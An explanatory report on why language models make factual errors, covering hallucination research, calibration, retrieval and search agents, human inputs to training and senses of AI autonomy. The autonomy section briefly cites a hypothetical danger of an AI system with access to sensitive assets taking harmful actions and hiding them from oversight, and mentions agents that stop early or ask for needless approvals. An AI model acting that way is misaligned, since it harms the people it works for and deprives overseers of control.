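# Why Language Models Still Make Factual Errors, How Far Their Training Depends on People, and Whether Capability Brings Autonomy

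## How a language model is made, and what counts as error, dependence and autonomy

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. By repeating this calculation, it can answer a question, translate a letter or write software. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. The strongest models now do work that few people can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. But language models also make factual errors, such as inventing dissertation titles and getting real people's birthdays wrong.

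Researchers have disagreed about why programs with such abilities still state falsehoods, how much human work goes into making them, and whether a more capable model is therefore more autonomous. Error, dependence and autonomy each cover several things, and telling them apart takes some idea of how developers make a model.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rare word, or a comma. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a list that developers fix before training starts.

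The model itself consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that released every stage of one model family's making, gives an idea of the scale: Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. From the tokens so far, the model calculates for every token on the list a probability of coming next. Over a whole text these probabilities multiply:

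P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". During training, a computer runs the model over existing text and compares each prediction with the token that followed. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The learning algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves to the next batch of text.

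Suppose a model is completing the sentence "X was born on", and a whole date is one token. If X is a head of state whose birthday appears in thousands of documents, the model may give the right date a probability of 97%. If X is a private person whose birthday appears nowhere in the data, the probabilities must still add up to 100%. Sentences of this form nearly always continue with a date, so the model puts nearly all its probability on dates, perhaps about 1/365, or 0.27%, on each. The software then draws one date at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and prints it. "14 March" looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 97% or 0.27%. Always choosing the most probable date would hardly help, since some date is always the most probable, even when its probability is low.

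In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the penalty depends only on which token came next. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for facts that follow no pattern, good prediction of this kind brings a certain rate of false statements. A model can also get a fact wrong when the correct version was in its training data. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traced false statements back to the pretraining text, allows for such cases, as well as cases where the text held a false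 version, a true one that misleads out of context, or none of these.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, program code and other text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text over all stages, along with more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

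After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent, which takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) lists the usual methods as supervised learning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3 went through them in that order. In supervised learning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of requests with good answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades its attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts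 more likely.

The boundary between the two stages has blurred. Olmo 3's developers added a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, which included some of the instructions and worked reasoning typical of post-training. A shorter stage on long documents followed. For the 32-billion-parameter model, all the training before post-training took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training took about nine. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

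### What counts as an error

Some outputs make false claims about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a claim that hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, though no such animal existed. Other outputs make claims that a supplied document does not support. The same survey gives a hypothetical example in which an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the agency rejected it. An unsupported claim can still be true, as when a summary adds a correct fact that the article lacks, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the mistake.

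Reasoning errors are another kind of mistake, in which the model has all the information it needs but reasons from it incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7.

Researchers draw these boundaries in different places, which makes their figures hard to compare. Kalai and colleagues classify the counting mistake as "intrinsic" hallucination, their term for output that contradicts the user's prompt. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, treats a break in logic within an answer as a failure of faithfulness. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests, reserves "extrinsic" hallucination for output that is inconsistent with the training data, and does not count an answer as a hallucination merely because the world has changed since that data was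 collected. By that standard, a model that names last year's prime minister as the current one has made a factual error without hallucinating. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the intrinsic–extrinsic distinction began with specific text-generation tasks, and some researchers now want to separate factuality from hallucination altogether. In their view, hallucination can be judged using only the evidence the model was supposed to use, without the outside authority needed to judge factuality.

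This report is mainly concerned with false claims about the world, especially in answers to closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, without search or supplied documents. "Hallucination" here means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know", which is neither right nor wrong.

The phrase "as if it knew" refers to the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of the model's answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, it is well calibrated if about 70 are right, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are. The confidence may be a figure the model writes out ("I am 70% sure") or the probability it calculates for the answer, and the two can differ.

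A model can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 for every stranger's birthday. Each date will be right about as often as the model predicts, but a date picked from the list will still be wrong 364 times in 365. The low probability prevents a hallucination only if it leads the model to abstain. Knowing a little can make calibration harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori by saying it doesn't know, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it is. OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

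### What people supply

Human work enters at every stage of training, and much of it looks nothing like writing text.

- Before training, engineers choose the architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), the tokenizer, and the learning algorithm with its settings. Olmo 3 is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Its developers decided that in three of every four layers each token should draw on only the 4,096 tokens before it, partly to keep the cost of running the model down.
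- Pretraining needs text, and decisions about which text to keep. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists crawled web pages with a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026, the public web archive Common Crawl and material from partners. It also lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. Filters screen the data for quality, safety, illegal content and personal information. Software does the screening, but people decide what it should look for.
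- Post-training needs example answers, tasks, ratings and scoring rules. Anthropic, in the system card (the safety and testing document) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes training the model towards the values in a written "constitution". Workers on outside platforms select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI, in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, traces improvements in the model's behavior partly to the mix of pretraining data and partly to grading during reinforcement learning.
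- Throughout, people choose the tests that decide which version survives. The Olmo 3 team had a computer group benchmarks according to 23,000 scores from 70 other models, then picked the cut-off by hand and moved a few tests between groups by hand as well. For supervised post-training they tried four learning rates, the setting that governs how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and compared the results.

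These arrangements seem fairly settled, at least at Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the training summary for the company's November models with earlier summaries and found no meaningful differences.

Models also write some of the training material. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic data (training text written by a model instead of a person) for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialized models to add data in subjects, languages and formats where suitable data was scarce, and worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office and knowledge work. Olmo 3's supervised examples include synthetic ones with long stretches of written-out reasoning.

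Dependence on people can mean dependence on their writing, their judgments of answers, or their decisions about design and goals, and these can change separately. A developer who replaces human-written examples with synthetic ones needs fewer writers, but someone still chooses the tasks, and the model that wrote the examples learned from human text. Counting human-written tokens is not enough to measure dependence, because a twenty-line scoring rule can steer an entire run of reinforcement learning.

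### Capability and three senses of autonomy

Capability is what a model can do when it performs well, as in the 30-hour formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reliability is how consistently the model does what it is capable of. Neither determines how much independence the model has, and "autonomy" can refer to at least three kinds of independence.

A system may be autonomous in the sense that it works without help. For example, an agent might receive a report of a software fault in the evening, then find and repair the fault on its own by morning.

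A system can act without approval if whoever runs it gives it permission. For example, an agent that handles complaints might be allowed to send a customer a refund without anyone confirming the payment first. Acting this way may take very little skill, as when an ordinary banking program pays standing orders every night. A highly capable agent can still be required to have a person confirm each command.

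Setting one's own aims goes further than either. An agent assigned to keep a mailing list tidy would be doing this if it decided that the firm should sell umbrellas and started looking for a supplier. Choosing the steps towards an assigned goal is not enough. The agent that repaired the software fault may have decided to write a test first, but somebody else set the goal of repairing it. The distinction is hard to draw when an instruction is as loose as "grow the business".

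Developers already treat unaided work and approval as separate practical problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for people who build software on the model, recommends one setting for long unattended runs and covers approvals under another heading. It helps users correct agents that stop before the work is done and agents that ask for approvals they don't need. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models, by contrast, uses "autonomy" for two different dangers. One is that a system with extensive access to sensitive assets takes harmful actions and conceals them from oversight. The other is that AI fully automates, or greatly speeds up, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development, which could happen even if people chose all the research goals.

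## Larger models were not always more truthful, 2018 to 2023

Researchers first measured invented content in tasks where they could check a program's output against a source, such as a photograph or a news article. Tests of what a model states from memory came later, and in one of them the biggest models did worst, which few people expected.

### Invented objects and unsupported summaries

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined programs that describe a photograph in one sentence. One program described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph showed no bench. Its caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure that compares a caption's wording with human-written captions. Another program's caption mentioned only the woman and her phone, and scored 0.54.

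The team therefore built a measure called CHAIR, which checks captions for 80 kinds of object instead of comparing their wording. Software finds the objects a caption mentions, allowing for synonyms, and looks for each one in the photograph's labels and in the captions people wrote for that photograph. CHAIR then gives the share of mentioned objects that are missing from the picture, and the share of captions with at least one such object. The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, and one of the three is invented.

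Depending on the program, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included an invented object. Programs with better standard scores usually invented objects less often, but not always. When developers trained one program directly to raise its CIDEr score, the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

To find out where the mistakes came from, Rohrbach and colleagues compared them with the predictions of two simpler models, one that used only the image and one that used only the preceding words. One captioning program described a plate of broccoli and mentioned a fork that wasn't there. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork". The programs that invented the most objects tended to make this sort of mistake, adding words that usually go with the preceding ones, whatever the picture shows.

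Four years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) said this research was still at an early stage. CHAIR remains in use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to models' detailed image descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Longer descriptions have more chances to include an invented object, so the paper's per-caption rate isn't comparable with the 2018 figures.

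Summaries were much worse than captions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had four systems each write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Three annotators marked any words that the article didn't support. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries had at least one word that all three marked. Some summaries misrepresented what was in the article. One, for example, called the candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. More often, the system added something that the article didn't mention. When annotators checked the summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia, over 90% of these additions were wrong.

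The BBC journalists' own summaries had a rate of 77%. Each was the introductory sentence of its article, and it often contained true facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat. A system trained on such examples learns to add facts, but has no access to the journalist's notes. A separate study, *FEQA* (2020), found that two systems trained on the BBC data made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences, while systems trained on summaries that stay close to the article's wording did significantly better. All these systems are now obsolete and had learned one narrow kind of summary, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant makes such errors.

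Maynez and colleagues also compared two systems with the same basic design, one that started from a pretrained language model and one that started from random numbers. The pretrained system's summaries were faithful to the article, or at least true, 34.7% of the time, against 25.3% for the other. More pretraining seemed to improve factual accuracy. Larger models also predicted text better and did better on most language tasks, so it was reasonable to expect that larger models and more data would fix factual errors too.

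### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) accepted that larger models might make fewer errors of some kinds. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model might. But they argued that scaling would make "imitative falsehoods" more common. These are false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them.

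One of their questions was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The answer from the smallest version of GPT-3, that you smash a mirror, was true but useless. The largest version's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

The training penalty from the previous section, −ln p, explains how this can happen. Suppose that 60 of every 100 training sentences about smashing a mirror go on to mention bad luck, and the other 40 mention broken glass. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. If it assigned 10% to bad luck and 90% to broken glass, the average would rise to 1.42. Training therefore pushes the model towards 60% for bad luck, whether or not the claim is true, and a larger model can get closer to that figure. Lin and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at each step, so a model that assigned 60% to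 bad luck would mention it every time.

The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would score 100% for truthfulness. Human judges therefore also rated whether each answer was informative.

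The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions. The human figure was 94%, though it came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

With the ordinary prompt, truthfulness fell as GPT-3 grew:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
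|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The decline looks less dramatic in the last column, which shows the share of answers that were both true and informative. That share was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Small models were truthful partly because they said so little. Similarly, the prompt behind the 58% score nearly tripled the largest model's truthfulness but reduced the share of informative answers from 98% to 63%. The share that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points.

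But vague answers can't fully explain the decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where the options were fixed. The team's selection of questions that GPT-3 got wrong can't fully explain it either. On the 380 unselected questions, the average truth score was 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 and 0.28 for the largest, and GPT-Neo/J, a model family that played no part in the selection, showed a similar decline. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. This is good evidence that the misconceptions caused the larger models' lower scores, although the team conceded that subtler weaknesses were harder to rule out.

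The trend did not last. In results that Lin and colleagues added later, models with further training, web search or more carefully filtered data scored better, and larger models began to do better again. By simple extrapolation, they calculated that InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on human ratings, would need 10²⁰ parameters to reach even 48% on the multiple-choice test, though they expected faster progress in practice. By January 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two options per question. Even models without post-training now seemed to improve with size, but they scored well below assistants of similar general ability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a critical size for pretrained models, below which better reasoning goes with less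 truthfulness and above which the two improve together. All the leading models it covers are above that size.

*Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025), showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version of the test without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. The test's creators responded with the two-option version. Nearly all models did better on it than on the original, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on the trick.

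The answers in the new version also contain clues to which one is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the useful information came from negation, partly because the right response to a myth is often "no". The best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was lower, at 66.9%, but it came from an 8-billion-parameter model and is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

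*BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's items word for word online, so they may have been in a model's training data, and *HalluLens* notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score today is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. The 2021 result is more reliable because people judged answers that the models wrote themselves, which surface clues in multiple-choice options could not have affected.

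### Asking a model to rate its own answers

TruthfulQA showed that models repeat falsehoods, but it did not show whether they can predict which of their answers are likely to be wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The first tests used multiple-choice questions. When the question listed all the options with letters, the probabilities the model gave to the letters matched how often those options were right. Calibration generally improved with model size and was good even on TruthfulQA, where larger models did not do worse in this format. But the format mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

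Next, the researchers had the model answer questions in its own words. They then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability it assigned to "(A)" as its confidence. They did this for trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and programming.

Without examples, the models' ratings of their own answers were poor and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 worked examples, the ratings were reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking it to rate one also helped, especially when answers were short. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

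Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the model learned to predict a two-thirds chance of success. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model could usually answer ranked above one it usually couldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. It scored only 0.61 on story completion, where it had no such training, but training on more tasks raised this to 0.85. Models were also somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's, which suggests they were learning more than which questions are hard for every model, but the effect was small.

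Model size may matter less than it seemed in 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer, when it grouped differently worded answers by meaning.

### What post-training did to calibration

Most of the models in the 2022 study had only been pretrained. One that had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings looked very poorly calibrated in a brief experiment. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised, because this training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely corrected the calibration with a single adjustment to the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The value they used, 2.5, changes probabilities of 95% and 5% for two options to roughly 76% and 24%.

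OpenAI observed the same loss in GPT-4 in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI compared, so the model hadn't become less knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular myths, the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training greatly improved its score.

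Later studies mostly agree that training after pretraining can worsen calibration, but the effect depends on the method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pretrained version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with preference optimization. Training on examples uses the −ln p penalty, which is lowest when probabilities match real frequencies, but preference optimization has no such property. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite of OpenAI's result in the Qwen3 family, where post-training improved calibration at every size tested. However, *SupportCal* (2026) reports that pretrained models are often better calibrated than the assistants made from them.

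Conversation itself may be part of the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Current models also differ widely in calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the human tester did better than any of them.

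Adjusting the temperature still improves calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a reference for GPT-4o and cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7%. But changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so a wrong answer that was the most probable stays the most probable, with a lower probability. By 2023, researchers had shown that a model can hold usable information about its own uncertainty, but they had not explained why it still so often gives a wrong answer when it could say "I don't know".

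## Letting models look things up and check their answers, 2020 to 2026

A model that never learned someone's birthday could look it up instead of guessing. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built a system that fetched passages from Wikipedia before writing an answer. Many assistants now search the web. Researchers have also tried to catch errors after the model answers, by comparing several answers to the same question or, in mathematics, having a computer check every step of a proof.

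### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, starts with a library. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things had similar lists. The system then handled each question in four steps:

1. Form a query. Another network turned the question into a list of numbers of the same length.
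2. Fetch passages. Software compared the question's list with the passages' lists and picked out the closest matches, five or ten of them during training.
3. Read them. BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question together with each passage.
4. Write the answer. BART calculated how probable an answer was given each passage, and the system combined the results, with more weight on passages that matched the question better.

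In one version of the system, the combined probability was:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Here Σ means the sum over the fetched passages. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the system fetches a passage about the bridge, weighted 0.7, and one about its architect, weighted 0.3. BART assigns "1932" a probability of 0.9 given the bridge passage and 0.2 given the architect passage. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69.

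The 2020 system stopped after giving its answer, although a user could inspect the passages it drew on. Assistants that search the web often add a fifth step, citing their sources.

Looking things up made models more accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, RAG gave the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no library. Lewis and colleagues also had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written by RAG and one by BART alone. The raters judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Developers could also swap in a newer library without retraining the model.

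Even when none of the fetched passages contained the answer, RAG was right 11.8% of the time. It could piece an answer together from clues in the passages or draw on what BART had learned in pretraining. That was useful, but it also means that a model given a document may still answer from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, notes that practical work often needs both the document and the model's memory, and gives the example of analyzing financial reports.

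### How each step fails

A chain of five steps can fail often even when each step usually works. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 77% of the time.

A system's choice of sources can lead to errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. The audit links this reliance on English sources to a gap in performance on Hindi news. An English page may give different figures from the local report the question was about.

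*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, found that models with web search could not directly open PDF files from the links they retrieved. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might find the right paper but be unable to read the details.

A system can also misreport a source that it has correctly identified. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the questions had to have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have caught this mistake.

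Some sources are themselves wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation before the charity published its fact checks, when a correction may have been hard to find, and some did so afterwards too.

A model can turn a true rule into a false one by leaving out a condition when it writes the answer. When the British consumer group Which? asked whether travel insurance was necessary, ChatGPT answered that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, a group of European countries without routine border checks between them. The requirement applies only to people traveling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. It's hard to tell from the answer alone whether ChatGPT failed to find the condition or found it but left it out.

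Citations can be wrong even when a source is available. According to Tech.co's *Study* (2025), a BBC study of chatbots' answers about the news found that more than 10% wrongly attributed quotes to BBC articles. A model without search can invent the source. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

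### Search agents

The 2020 system searched a fixed library once, using the question as the query. A search agent writes its own search terms, looks through the results, opens some of the pages and then either searches again or answers. If the first search finds nothing useful, the agent can try different terms, so one failed step doesn't have to lead to a bad answer.

Fan and colleagues used a system of this kind to check other models' claims. For each claim, a language model writes a search query and gets back five possible sources. The system opens at most two web pages and one PDF, and selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. If there isn't enough evidence, the model rewrites the query and tries again, up to five times. Another step checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim.

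Agents have become very good at finding things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%, and OpenAI's previous model 90.4%. But BrowseComp questions have short answers, so a high score is only weak evidence that an agent can write a three-page report in which every sentence matches its source.

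Search agents now also help rank other models. Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, has added a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, because voters find accuracy hard to judge. Its system splits answers into individual claims and has search agents check those that can be verified online. This is much faster than checking by hand, but the checker has the same weaknesses as any other search agent. If the model and the checker rely on the same mistaken web page, the checker will accept the model's error as correct.

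### Checking by agreement

Another way to catch errors is to ask a model the same question several times. Its answers should agree if it has learned the answer, but will often differ if it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

First, the model answers the same question several times, with its usual random choice of tokens. A language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" would go together as answers to a question about a sculptor's birthplace. The final step is to calculate how spread out the answers are:

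H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the model answers the birthplace question ten times, with these results:

| Answers | Semantic entropy, H |
|---|---|
| 10 Lyon | 0 |
| 9 Lyon, 1 Ghent | 0.33 |
| 4 Lyon, 3 Ghent, 2 Turin, 1 Porto | 1.28 |

A developer could choose a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and have the assistant abstain or search the web whenever H exceeded it. Sorting by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If all ten answers meant Lyon but no two used the same words, a calculation based on wording alone would give 2.30, the same as for ten different cities.

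Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is again chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the sorting, so it still misranked about one pair in five. Asking ten times also takes roughly ten times as much computation as asking once.

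This method catches errors like DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, for which H was 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. The model's counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" varied between 2 and 3, which would also raise a warning, but choosing the more common answer would not have helped because both were wrong.

The method cannot detect a mistake that a model makes every time. A model that has thoroughly learned the myth about broken mirrors may answer "seven years of bad luck" ten times out of ten. H is then zero, as it would be for a correct answer that the model knew well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aimed the method only at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name any French city.

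### Errors that remain when models can search

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT made mistakes with web browsing switched on, using real users' conversations. These were its results in 2025:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
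| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 thinking and o3 both work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-5 thinking, the newer model, made about a third as many false claims as o3. OpenAI counted nearly as many correct claims per response, so the improvement didn't come simply from saying less. Still, 4.5% of the newer model's claims were false, or roughly one for every three responses.

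Later error rates are much lower, but they seem to come from a different test. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports OpenAI's finding that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking's earlier rate was 4.5%, yet its share of responses with a major error was higher in the new comparison, at 7.3%. The drop from 1.1% to 0.8% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the drop from 4.5% to 0.8%. OpenAI gives a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, but that test seems to cover false claims the model makes about its own abilities.

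Short questions with a single settled answer are now fairly easy for a model that can search. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 thinking with web search, and about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement. They designed HalluHard to be harder, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many on subjects that few web pages cover. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

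For each model, the team sampled 100 opening questions in each field except programming and checked up to five claims from every answer. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or was wrong, or if the source didn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, they looked for invented software packages and functions, and a single one was enough to fail the whole response. The table gives the resulting hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models they tested both with and without search:

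| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine. In two places the rate rose slightly, possibly by chance. For research questions, the team also counted bad references separately from unsupported content. With search, the models mostly stopped inventing papers, and the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. This difference may come from their choice of sources, since Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers,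 which are often PDFs.

A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination in these rates, though not under the definition used elsewhere in this report. The rates therefore do not mean that half of GPT-5.2's statements about research were false. The automatic judge is also imperfect. On more than 120 claims about research, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% about whether the reference supported the claim. Both models are now about a year old, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The finding that a real source often fails to support the claim attached to it is more likely to last.

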